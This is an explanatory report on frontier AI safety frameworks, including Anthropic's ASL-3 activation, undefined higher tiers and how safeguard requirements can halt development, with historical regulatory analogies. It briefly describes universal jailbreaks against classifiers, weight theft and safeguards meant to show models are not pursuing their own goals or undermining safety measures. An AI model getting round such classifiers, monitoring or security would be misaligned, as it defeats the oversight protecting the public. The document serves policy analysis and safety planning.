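# Safeguard requirements that halt AI development when no adequate safeguard exists

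## How safety frameworks tie dangerous capabilities to required safeguards

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer describes abilities that would make its models dangerous and lists the safeguards it will have in place once a model has them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. These policies describe the safeguards for moderately dangerous models in some detail. For the most dangerous models, developers sometimes left the safeguards undefined or set a standard that no company could meet at the time, so following the policy strictly would have required them to stop development. Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy in February 2026 and gave as one reason that it could hardly meet the higher requirements alone.

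The idea of such policies came from METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's undated index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists Mistral AI and Zhipu AI among the signatories without a framework. The policies have different titles, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

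Each company writes its own framework, applies it to its own models and can change it. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but they still choose most of its contents.

### The if-then commitment

The core of a safety framework is a conditional promise called an if-then commitment. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if it needs time to prepare them.

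The worked example there concerns weapons of mass destruction. If a model could coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing such a weapon, the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice. The developer may also store the model only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain it.

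Much of the appeal of these commitments is that people can support them without agreeing on when, or whether, dangerous capabilities will appear. People who think the capabilities are coming soon can expect real safeguards soon, while those who think they are decades off or will never come accept little more than the cost of regular testing. The commitments also give a company a reason to plan, since a team that expects a dangerous model in two years knows what it has to build by then.

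A working commitment has four parts. The first is a capability threshold, a written description of the ability that triggers the requirement. Most frameworks set thresholds for help with biological weapons, for cyberattacks, and for automating AI research. The second is an evaluation, a set of tests that show how close a model is to the threshold. The third is the required safeguard, meaning any measure that lowers the risk from a capable model. The fourth is a rule about what the developer may not do without that safeguard. A threshold and its safeguards make up a tier.

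The ideal test of whether a model helps novices build a weapon would be to give them the model and some equipment and see whether they succeed, but nobody can run that experiment. Testers instead use laboratory tasks with harmless substitutes, or question sets about chemistry and biology, which are deliberately easier than building a weapon. A model that fails these tests is probably safe in this respect, but passing them doesn't establish that a model is dangerous.

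The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect in May 2025 required the company to show that a model was well below each capability threshold, using versions of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. If the company could not show this, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold. It had to do a full assessment when a model became "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested, which meant either a fourfold rise in effective compute (a measure that combines raw computing power with better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements in how people use and fine-tune the model.

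### Two kinds of safeguard, and the stages they control

To prevent misuse, developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter conversations and watch for abuse. To guard against harmful behavior by the model itself, they monitor its actions and try to show that it is not pursuing goals of its own. For example, Anthropic's threshold for a model that could replace an entry-level researcher at the company required a written case that Anthropic had identified the risks from misaligned goals and reduced them to an acceptable level.

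Other safeguards protect the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can remove the refusal training and run the model on their own machines, where the filters on the company's public product don't apply. Security controls therefore matter as soon as the weights exist, even if the company never sells access to the model.

The difference determines whether a missing safeguard can block a model's training, its use inside the company, or its release to the public. Under the framework of G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, the company must restrict a model's deployment if it cannot achieve the necessary protection against misuse, and must pause further development if it cannot achieve the necessary security. Anthropic's 2025 text worked in much the same way, because the company could continue training once it met the security standard,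 even if it had not yet met the misuse standard.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of severity. A model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical if it could open new ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

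A model that can do AI research or break into computer systems can do harm from inside the company that made it. Outsiders see internal use less than any other stage, and safety frameworks cover it unevenly. Google DeepMind reviews large-scale internal deployment of models that could speed up AI research, but its review for misuse risks covers only external deployment. Anthropic's 2025 deployment standards were meant to cover employees as well as customers.

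METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Six companies appear on both lists: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The wording ranges from a firm promise to stop to NVIDIA's mention of "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", so the totals overstate how much the companies agree. The totals are also based on the texts before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

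### Who decides

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job is to see that the company follows the policy, formally decided whether a model was safely below a threshold and whether the safeguards met the standard. For each decision, they worked from a written report setting out the case.

If the two officers chose to go ahead, they first had to share the decision with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults. The policy gave neither body a vote on the individual model. The board's formal power was to approve changes to the policy, which the same two officers proposed. Staff could report breaches anonymously. About once a year, an outside reviewer was to check whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, but not whether its judgements were right.

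At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk.

Both arrangements leave the decision with people who are also responsible for the company's products and revenue. Their decisions may still be right, but how much any tier constrains the company depends on their judgement, which nobody outside the company can overrule under the framework alone.

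### ASL-3, from threshold to activation

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are numbered sets of safeguards, modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous organisms. Until May 2025 all of the company's models ran under ASL-2, a baseline that included refusal training and defences against opportunistic thieves. Anthropic documented the introduction of the next level, ASL-3, in enough detail to follow it from start to finish.

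The threshold, labelled CBRN-3, was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That help was measured by comparing what such people could do with full access to the model, some funding and up to a year with what they could do with the online resources of 2023. A model that reached this threshold needed ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft.

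Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released earlier in 2025, was far enough below the threshold to stay at ASL-2. But it had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons, so Anthropic decided to prepare the stronger protections for its next leading model, Claude Opus 4, whether or not it had established that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the proxy tests, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4 improved less and did not approach the threshold.

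Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the capability threshold, and its policy treated this the same as concluding that the model had crossed it. The company announced the new protections on 22 May 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*) and called them precautionary. It kept the option of returning to ASL-2 if further testing showed that the model fell short of the threshold. It also checked, as the policy required, that Opus 4 did not need the level above ASL-3.

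To guard against misuse, Anthropic had first asked biosecurity experts how a model could do the most damage. They said it would be by giving long, repeated help with a difficult process, since making such weapons takes skill and often fails at one or two bottleneck steps. The company could therefore ignore isolated facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin, and concentrate on universal jailbreaks, prompting techniques that reliably defeat a model's protections across many questions.

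The main defence was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read Claude's inputs and outputs in real time and blocked a narrow class of harmful content. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless requests. It backed them up with slower monitoring, rewards for outsiders who reported jailbreaks, and a procedure for fixing new jailbreaks within days or weeks. Vetted organisations with legitimate needs could get exemptions.

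Anthropic added more than 100 controls to protect its model weights from theft. An employee who wanted access to the weights needed a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval, and the access expired after a limited time. Company devices ran only approved software. According to its report *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the least conventional measure was a cap on the rate at which data could leave the systems that hold the weights. The weight files are very large, so a slow enough connection gives defenders time to notice a theft in progress.

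Anthropic could build these safeguards partly because most of the security work was ordinary good practice at other careful organisations, and the company only had to adopt it. The limited range of attackers that ASL-3 covered helped even more. It had to withstand criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and untargeted state hacking, but not states that singled Anthropic out or the ten or so non-state groups with comparable means.

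The safeguards also took a manageable share of Anthropic's resources. The company had expected security to need 5 to 10 per cent of its staff, and 5.2 per cent counted as meeting the requirement. Its tests suggested that the classifiers would need only moderate extra computing. Anthropic had also had time to prepare, since its non-binding plans from October 2024 already included the real-time classifiers, the approval rule for weights and the restriction on software.

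This success supports only limited conclusions. Anthropic judged its own safeguards against a standard that it had rewritten in 2024 to describe outcomes rather than specific measures. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold covers four kinds of weapons. Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, had found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, which the company said it could fix.

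The standard had also just become easier to meet. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its security requirement covered, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). The policy defines these insiders as people who have standing access to the systems that process the weights, or the right to request temporary access. Earlier wording had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Even so, the tier did change what the company built and when, as intended.

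### When the safeguard is missing

The same policy set out what Anthropic would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready. It could first use temporary measures that gave equal assurance, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If those failed, it would replace the model with a weaker one or delete the weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place. Anthropic expected to rarely need the harsher steps.

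That sequence suits a delay, since it assumes the company has written down a standard and can meet it with more work. Both were true for ASL-3, whose safeguards the policy described as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Neither was certain at higher levels. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had left ASL-4 and beyond largely undefined, and that some of the protections it had in mind might be impossible for one company to provide.

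According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, a developer that cannot put the required safeguards in place, for example because they do not exist, should neither deploy nor even store a model that has reached the threshold, and will probably have to pause development once warning signs appear. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that companies should pause now, because models already show troubling behaviour and nobody knows which mitigations are appropriate. Companies have more reason than either writer to interpret the rule differently.

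## When a safeguard requirement amounts to a halt

A safety framework can stop a company's work without containing an order to stop. The usual rule forbids some activity, such as further training, on any model with a certain dangerous capability unless a specified safeguard is in place. If that safeguard is unavailable, the developer may not carry out the activity on such a model. The result is a de facto halt.

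The halt ends if S becomes available, the rule is changed or withdrawn, or the developer concludes that the model does not have C. The last two would not make the model any safer.

S may be unavailable because nobody knows how to build it. Even if engineers know how, the company may be unable to afford it or may need years to finish it, which makes the tier infeasible. The company may also never have described S, which leaves the tier undefined. No measure can then count as S, however good, because there is no standard to compare it with.

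### Delays, release restrictions and stop lines

How much work stops depends on which activities the requirement covers. A rule against public release restricts only release, so halting development takes a rule that covers training and, for some models, internal use. Even that rule applies only to one company and to models with the capability that triggers the requirement. The company can keep selling its older models and training weaker ones while its rivals carry on as before.

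An unconditional stop line, or red line, names no safeguard that would let development continue. A company that promises never to build a model able to copy itself onto other computers cannot get past the line by offering better monitoring. It can only change the promise or show that the model lacks the ability. A conditional rule therefore gives the company much more reason to fund safeguard research, because an adequate safeguard would let it proceed. But a stop line applies before anyone builds the model, while a conditional rule usually takes effect only after the developer has found the specified capability in a model, when the weights already exist and can be stolen. The Carnegie Endowment primer's advice to pause at the warning signs is an attempt to close this gap.

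A delay differs from a halt mainly in what the developer knows. If Claude Opus 4 had been ready before its classifiers, Anthropic would have waited for work that it understood and could schedule. In a de facto halt, nobody can say when the safeguard will be ready. The boundary is blurred because a delay becomes a halt if the engineers run into a problem they can't solve. A team facing a delay will probably work harder on the safeguard, while a team that sees no end to the wait has more to gain from changing the rule.

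### Three readings of an undefined tier

Suppose a policy describes a capability threshold but says only that the company will specify the safeguards later. A model then reaches the threshold, and people disagree about what the company may do.

On the loosest reading, a developer may do as it likes until the required safeguards are specified, because no act can breach a requirement with no content. A lawyer might argue that nobody can comply with terms that don't exist yet. But this reading would place more restrictions on a moderately dangerous model than on an extremely dangerous one, and it is hard to believe that anyone who wrote such a threshold meant that.

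Read strictly, the tier is a ban, because the company may proceed only with S in place and S does not exist. This reading follows the rule's wording and fits its purpose, since a company that cannot describe adequate protection is unlikely to have it. But the company can lift the ban itself by writing a standard, and the rule does not specify how strict that standard must be.

On the remaining reading, the company must write the standard before the model arrives and then meet it. It breaks this promise if a model reaches the threshold before the standard is written, even if it locks the model away the same day. This reading explains how a company could publish an undefined tier in good faith. The company does not yet know enough about future models to choose the safeguards, and it commits to finding out in time. It is also easier for outsiders to check that a standard has been published than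 that a safeguard works. But here too, the company could fulfil its duty with a hasty or lenient standard.

A developer can remove some of this ambiguity with more explicit wording. OpenAI's framework, for instance, calls for a halt to further development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards, which rules out reading the requirement as leaving the company free to continue in the meantime.

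The wording that ends the halt matters just as much, because a halt "until specified" can be much shorter than a halt "until in place". Suppose a company needs 2 months to write a standard and 20 months to build the safeguards it requires, and starts when a model reaches the threshold. The company can resume after 2 months, with none of the safeguards built, if the halt ends on specification, but must wait 22 months if the safeguards have to be in place. A policy can contain both conditions, allowing the company to start building the safeguards once the standard is written but to resume training only once they are finished. Anyone estimating how long a tier would stop a company therefore has to check whether the policy includes the second condition.

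### How long a halt lasts

Let T_C be the number of months until the developer first has a model with C, and T_S the number of months until S is in place. The length of the halt is

max(0, T_S − T_C).

A safeguard requirement halts development only if the capability it applies to arrives before the safeguard is ready, and the halt lasts until it is. Requiring a safeguard that takes ten years to build causes no halt if the capability is eleven years away.

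Nobody knows when the capability or the safeguard will arrive, so a calculation has to use ranges. This example assumes, for illustration, that the capability is equally likely to arrive at any time from 6 to 18 months from now, the safeguard at any time from 12 to 36 months from now, and that neither date affects the other. The safeguard can then come first only if both arrive between months 12 and 18. The chance of the safeguard arriving in that period is 1 in 4, and the chance of the capability doing so is 1 in 2. If both do, each is equally likely to come first. The probability that the safeguard comes first is therefore 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16, or about 6 per cent, which leaves a probability of about 94 per cent that a halt occurs. The halt lasts about 12 months on average, counting cases without a halt as zero.

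Shifting the ranges changes the result a good deal:

| Assumed dates, in months from now | Chance of a halt | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Capability 6–18, safeguard 12–36 | 94% | 12 months |
| Capability 6–18, safeguard 6–30 | 75% | 7 months |
| Capability 6–18, safeguard 0–24 | 50% | 3 months |
| Capability 0–12, safeguard 12–36 | 100% | 18 months |

If a company finishes its safeguard a year earlier, the average halt falls from 12 months to about 3. Faster capability progress lengthens the halt unless it also speeds up work on safeguards. It might, since a model that is good at AI research could also help with safety research. The arrival dates of the capability and the safeguard would then be correlated, which would violate the assumption that they are independent.

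The averages also assume that somebody eventually builds the safeguard. If there is a 10 per cent chance that nobody ever does, and the other figures stay as in the top row, the median halt grows only from 12 months to about 13. But in one case out of ten, the halt lasts until the company changes its rule or its finding about the model. A tier is infeasible when the chance that nobody ever builds the safeguard is large.

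The actual halt could be shorter than the formula gives. If the developer takes three months to recognise that a model has C, a 12-month gap produces a halt of only nine months. During the other three, the developer is unknowingly working on a dangerous model without the safeguard.

### From the written rule to an actual stop

Some people count these tiers as a pause that developers have already agreed to. Their argument needs five premises:

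1. A model will reach the capability.
2. The required safeguard will be missing when it does.
3. The developer will find that the model has reached the threshold.
4. The rule will still be in force.
5. The developer will obey it.

If all five premises are true, the developer stops. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Critics usually dispute the last three, which the developer has the most control over.

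Because all five premises have to hold, moderate doubt about each leads to a lot of doubt about the conclusion. If each has an assumed probability of 80 per cent, given that the ones before it are true, the chance of a halt is about 33 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is 59 per cent. Someone who is almost sure about the technology may still expect no halt. If they assign 95 per cent each to the arrival of the capability and the absence of the safeguard, but 60 per cent to each of the three premises about the developer's conduct, the chance of a halt is about 19 per cent.

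The consequences depend on which premise fails. If the capability never arrives, or the safeguard is ready in time, no halt is needed. The rule may even have worked by making the company prepare. If the developer misjudges the model, rewrites the rule or ignores it, work continues on a dangerous model without the safeguard. With the same assumed figures, that happens in about 71 per cent of cases. So the fact that a tier has never stopped anyone is not evidence for or against it unless one knows which premise failed.

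The premises about conduct also depend on the premise about the safeguard. The further away the safeguard is, the more a company would lose by halting, and the stronger its incentive to find that its model is just below the threshold or that the rule needs revising. Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 has become the main example of such a revision. Someone could therefore expect developers to honour a two-month delay but doubt that they would honour a two-year halt under the same clause. The opposing view is that a published rule makes it harder to go ahead, since the company has to explain itself to staff, customers and regulators. On that view, even a rule that the company loosens will slow it down, though perhaps by less than the original wording implied.

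### California's bar on new nuclear plants

American lawmakers and regulators have applied conditional rules like this to power stations, mines and cars, and the outcomes of several resulting halts, or threatened halts, are now known. These cases are an easier test of such a rule than a company's policy about its own products, because public authorities enforced the rules and courts could review their actions.

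Used nuclear fuel stays radioactive for thousands of years, and the United States has never had a permanent place to put it. In 1976 California barred its Energy Commission from certifying a new nuclear plant until the Commission found that there existed, with federal approval, "a demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste". The Commission then had to report the finding to the legislature, which could reject it. The law exempted the existing plants at Diablo Canyon and San Onofre, as the Independent Institute's *Ensuring Power Reliability in California* (2026) notes. Neither the utilities nor the state could supply the missing safeguard, permanent disposal, on their own, because approval had to come from the federal government.

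Two utilities, Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison, sued in 1978. The trial court found that the condition, together with the Commission's failure to make the required findings, made further investment in nuclear plants "an unreasonable risk". It also found that the companies would revive their plans if the court struck the provisions down. That is fairly good evidence that the rule, and not just a lack of interest, was holding them back.

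The utilities argued that Congress had reserved nuclear regulation for the federal government, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). The justices agreed that only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety, but they accepted California's explanation that its purpose was economic. If reactors have nowhere to send their spent fuel, their storage pools fill up and the plants may have to close, which makes them a poor investment. The federal regulator was still willing to license reactors while the waste problem was unsolved, but the Court pointed out that a federal licence allows a utility to build a plant without requiring it to.

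The safeguard never came, so the halt stayed. The federal government spent twenty years on a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada and then abandoned it. In 2026, fifty years after the legislature passed the ban, the Independent Institute, which wants it repealed, still treats it as in force. Opponents have also tried to narrow the ban. The American Nuclear Society's *California bill looks to craft advanced nuclear exception to moratorium* describes a bill to exempt "advanced" reactors. The bill defines these broadly enough to include large conventional designs that federal regulators have already certified, so little of the halt would be left if it became law.

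California's bar on building nuclear plants probably lasted partly because utilities could build other kinds of power plants instead. An AI company that has to stop work on its best model has no such substitute.

### The federal licensing suspension of 2012

The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept licensing reactors despite the same lack of a repository, because it forecast that one would become available. In 1984 it predicted a repository by 2007–2009. In 1990 it changed the date to 2025, and in 2010 it dropped the date and found that a repository would be available "when necessary".

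New York, three other states, an Indian community and several environmental groups challenged that last finding and won in June 2012. In *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many cases against government agencies, held that the Commission had to consider what would happen if no repository was ever built. "Reasonable assurance" of success did not make failure so unlikely that the Commission could ignore its effects. The judges also found that the Commission had not properly examined leaks and fires at the pools where plants keep used fuel. They threw out the finding and the rule based on it.

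On 7 August 2012, in its order *Calvert Cliffs Nuclear Project, LLC*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission voted 5–0 to issue no licence that depended on the rejected finding until it had dealt with the court's objections. The suspension covered only the final licensing step, and staff went on reviewing applications. Even the groups that had petitioned for a suspension had not asked the Commission to stop the reviews. Power Magazine reported that no licence decisions were imminent, so the suspension had little effect on the industry at first.

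The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lifted the suspension on 26 August 2014 in *Calvert Cliffs 3 Nuclear Project, LLC*. By then its staff had produced a new rule and an environmental study of storing used fuel, which considered the possibility that no repository ever opens. The country was still no closer to having a repository. In the following weeks opponents petitioned for another suspension until the Commission made formal findings about safety, and the Commission refused. The D.C. Circuit (2016) upheld the new rule but observed that the United States still had no permanent solution for its waste.

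California required a means of disposal to exist, and its halt has lasted half a century. The federal suspension required only an adequate analysis of the consequences of having no means of disposal, and it lasted two years. This is similar to the difference between "until in place" and "until specified". An agency can end the second kind of halt with its own staff and a public consultation. The federal suspension was not a commitment to solve the waste problem, but it still had some value, because the Commission had to redo its analysis of leaks and fires and study the effects of never having a repository, which it had left out in 2010.

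### Wisconsin's mining moratorium

Mining sulfide ore, in which metals are mixed with sulfide minerals, can release acid and heavy metals into nearby water. The Wisconsin Legislature's *1997 Wisconsin Act 171* (1998) barred the state from issuing permits for such mines until its Department of Natural Resources had determined that a mine in comparable rock in the United States or Canada had operated for at least ten years without causing this pollution. The department also had to determine that a mine in such rock had been closed for at least ten years without causing it. Supporters called it the "Prove It First" law.

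The standard of proof was high. A mine failed if any legal proceeding had found a breach of environmental law, and an agreement to take corrective action counted as such a finding even if the company admitted nothing. The department also could not rely on a mine that was on the federal list of priority toxic sites, or one whose owner had gone out of business and left nobody liable.

A single new mine would also have needed at least twenty years to pass both parts of the test. Separate mines could pass the two parts at the same time, and the Sierra Club's *History and background* reports that the department accepted this, which the group considers contrary to the law's clear intention. The halt limited the evidence that could end it, because any new proof had to come from elsewhere while Wisconsin allowed no new sulfide mines. An AI developer could be in a worse position. If it stops work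 on the world's most capable model, there may be no comparable model on which anyone can test the safeguards.

The department never determined that a mining company had met the conditions, according to InfoSuperior's *Wisconsin Sulfide Mining Ban Eliminated*. This doesn't prove that no clean mine existed, because the department could make a determination only from information supplied by permit applicants, and companies may not have thought an application worth the money. Supporters of repeal argued that Wisconsin already had a clean example in the Flambeau copper and gold mine near Ladysmith. A 2017 legal note on LexBlog says the mine operated from roughly 1993 to 1997, well short of ten years. It could at most have satisfied the closure test, and monitoring after it closed had shown elevated copper levels.

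The legislature ended the dispute by repealing the moratorium. In 1998 the Assembly had voted 91–6 on the final amendment (Wisconsin Legislature, 1998), and the Sierra Club gives the Senate vote as 29–3. The repeal passed the Senate 19–14 and the Assembly 53–38. It became law in December 2017 as *2017 Wisconsin Act 134* (Wisconsin Legislature, 2017) and took effect in July 2018, twenty years after the halt began.

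The state replaced the requirement for a record of ten clean years with a weaker condition that relies on a forecast by officials. The department now has to find that the technology proposed for a mine is capable of complying with pollution laws. Similarly, an AI framework can require safeguards that have already withstood real attackers or safeguards that the developer expects to withstand them.

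### The 1975 car standards

Congress took a different approach to car exhaust, setting a limit that no manufacturer could yet meet. The Clean Air Amendments of 1970 required 1975 models to emit at least 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than the 1970 standards allowed. Read literally, the rule barred the sale of most new cars if manufacturers didn't develop the technology in time. Its sponsors meant to "force the state of the art". They had some reason to think pressure would work, because the Justice Department had sued the four largest manufacturers in 1969 for conspiring to delay pollution controls.

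The law also specified in advance how manufacturers could get more time, a provision one senator called a "realistic escape hatch". The head of the Environmental Protection Agency could suspend the standards for one year if the manufacturers had tried in good faith to meet them, the technology was not available, and a suspension was essential to the public interest. He also had to consider a separate study of the technology by the National Academy of Sciences.

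Volvo and four American companies applied in the spring of 1972, and the agency's head, William Ruckelshaus, turned them down in May. The D.C. Circuit described the evidence he had in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). Of the roughly 500 vehicles that companies had tested, only one had met the limits, and none had been driven the 50,000 miles for which a car had to comply. The National Academy had concluded that the technology was not available at the time. Ruckelshaus came to the opposite conclusion by adjusting the companies' figures to account for lead in fuel, wear and the replacement of worn parts, and then predicting how the 1975 cars would perform.

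The judges accepted that he could rely on a prediction, but in February 1973 they sent the decision back and asked for much firmer support. They thought it would be worse to wrongly refuse more time than to wrongly grant it. A wrong refusal could damage an industry on which, by the court's figures, 28 per cent of the non-farm workforce depended, while a wrong extension would mean another year of dirtier air. An AI developer could make the same argument for going ahead without a safeguard, but it would be weaker, because a year of extra exhaust is a limited harm, whereas the thresholds in safety frameworks describe harms that might be very large and irreversible.

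In April 1973 Ruckelshaus granted the one-year delay, with conditions. His decision, printed in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973), set temporary limits for the 1975 models. Outside California, manufacturers could meet them on most cars without catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases chemically. In California, which bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, the limits were tight enough to require converters on every passenger car. Ruckelshaus feared that fitting converters to the whole fleet at once could cause parts shortages and faulty assembly. Starting with fewer cars would give each company some practice before the full standard applied in 1976. General Motors and Ford had already said that such a start was feasible, and his decision required them to make it.

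Converters reached the market with the 1975 models, so the rule brought the safeguard into use although it missed its deadline. The manufacturers had to apply for the extension to an official who had already refused them once, and he gave them part of what they wanted in return for progress he could check. Pressure on the standards continued. Ford (1975), in *Statement by the President*, recalled that he had asked Congress earlier that year to modify the emission rules so that cars could use less fuel.

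## Capability tiers whose safeguards were left undefined

California and Wisconsin specified what would end their halts, but AI developers have often not done so for their most dangerous models. Anthropic and OpenAI each described abilities well beyond those of their current models and put off specifying some or all of the safeguards. Between September 2023 and May 2025, both companies reworded these commitments, changing what would have to stop and what would allow work to resume.

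### Anthropic's first policy

The first version of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, set out safeguards for ASL-2 and ASL-3. In its table of levels, the ASL-4 row contained only a note that Anthropic would define the capabilities and warning tests before training ASL-3 models. The row for ASL-5 and above contained an ellipsis.

Even so, Anthropic wrote that following the policy "implies that we commit to pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for their level. When it announced the policy, it wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause" training in that situation. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of its own policy.

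Anthropic designed the pause to begin before a model became dangerous. It planned to test models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and it set the tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute of the level it considered dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided triggering a test could grow at most fourfold in effective compute before the next one, so it would still need at least 1.5 times as much to reach the dangerous level.

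If a test triggered before the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it could write new tests, update the policy and continue. If the model really was close to the next level, the company promised not to resume training until it had defined that level, updated the policy and implemented the containment measures, which are mainly protections against theft of the weights. If a model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights and its senior officers would decide whether to delete them.

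The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Customers would keep the models they already had while staff worked on the missing safeguards.

Anthropic was less consistent about what it had to write in advance. In its announcement, it said it would write the ASL-4 safeguards before it reached ASL-3. In the policy, it promised at one point to "define ASL-4" by then, but the detailed commitments covered only the capabilities and the tests. This difference matters because a company can describe a dangerous ability and test for it without knowing how to make a model with that ability safe.

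Anthropic published a guess at what ASL-4 would involve. Stealing the model would have to be prohibitively expensive for a state, even one helped by many employees and the model itself. The company would need enough progress in safety research to argue that its models would not try to undermine its safety measures. Automated systems would monitor all use of the model, with alarms that triggered a shutdown, and outside auditors would check the measures. Anthropic expected the security to require new research and several years of planning, and it warned that the final version would probably look very different. Even if Anthropic had adopted this sketch as the standard, meeting it would have been infeasible in 2023.

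### Revisions in 2024 and 2025

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 15 October 2024, separated capability thresholds from safeguards. "ASL", which had also been a label for models, now referred only to a set of safeguards. Anthropic had not yet defined the ASL-4 safeguards or finished the thresholds that would require them, but it promised to test any model that passed an ASL-3 threshold against these "forthcoming" thresholds before deploying it.

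Anthropic had partly defined the safeguards for its AI research threshold, which covered models that could replace an entry-level researcher or dramatically speed up AI progress. Both kinds of model needed at least ASL-3 security, and Anthropic expected to require more, including a strong argument about the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. It would settle the details when its models could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

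Anthropic defined the missing thresholds in version 2.1, effective 31 March 2025. One of them, CBRN-4, was the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme. Under the working definition, a model reached this threshold if it could enable a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to come close to a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

The company also divided the AI research threshold in two. AI R&D-4 covered automating an entry-level researcher's job, and AI R&D-5 covered the dramatic acceleration, which Anthropic now defined numerically. It estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the computing power used to train leading models grew by a factor of 4.2 a year, better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8, and improvements made after training contributed another factor of 3. The product is about 35 a year. A model would reach AI R&D-5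 if it led to two years of such progress in one, a factor of 35², or 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

At the same time, the company dropped its promise to define the next level's tests by the time it built models at the current level, which removed a deadline that outsiders could check. According to the change log in version 2.2, thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels, so the promise added needless complexity. Anthropic instead promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

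Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 14 May 2025, still left these safeguards undefined. Anthropic "expected" CBRN-4 to require the ASL-4 standards for deployment and security, and planned to explain those standards in a future update. AI R&D-5 required at least the ASL-4 security standard, which the company described only as protection against theft by states. Anthropic thought a higher standard might be necessary.

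The policy gave much less guidance on missing ASL-4 safeguards than on missing ASL-3 safeguards. The temporary measures, the deletion of weights and the pause in training all applied to a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards. For other thresholds, Anthropic promised to describe the safeguards as soon as feasible, and before training or deploying a model that reached the threshold. This clause required Anthropic only to describe the safeguards. The requirement to have them in place came from the policy's opening commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

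Read strictly, another clause gave Anthropic no permission even to keep the weights of a model at CBRN-4. It allowed the company to deploy or store a model if the model was far enough below the ASL-3 thresholds, or if the ASL-3 safeguards were in place and the model was far enough below the next set of thresholds. A model at CBRN-4 met neither condition. But the policy also let the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive settle unintended ambiguities, and they would probably have looked for a less drastic reading.

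When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it had defined the capabilities for the next tier but not the safeguards. Under its 2023 announcement, it should have defined those safeguards by then, but that wording no longer applied. The tiers stayed in the policy until the company rewrote it in February 2026, and the April version included an appendix of notes on the ASLs.

### The pass mark in OpenAI's beta

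Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, the company would score each model from low to critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and the model's ability to act on its own. It would score the model before and after adding safeguards. For the first score, testers would make the model as dangerous as they knew how. OpenAI could release a model only if its score after safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below.

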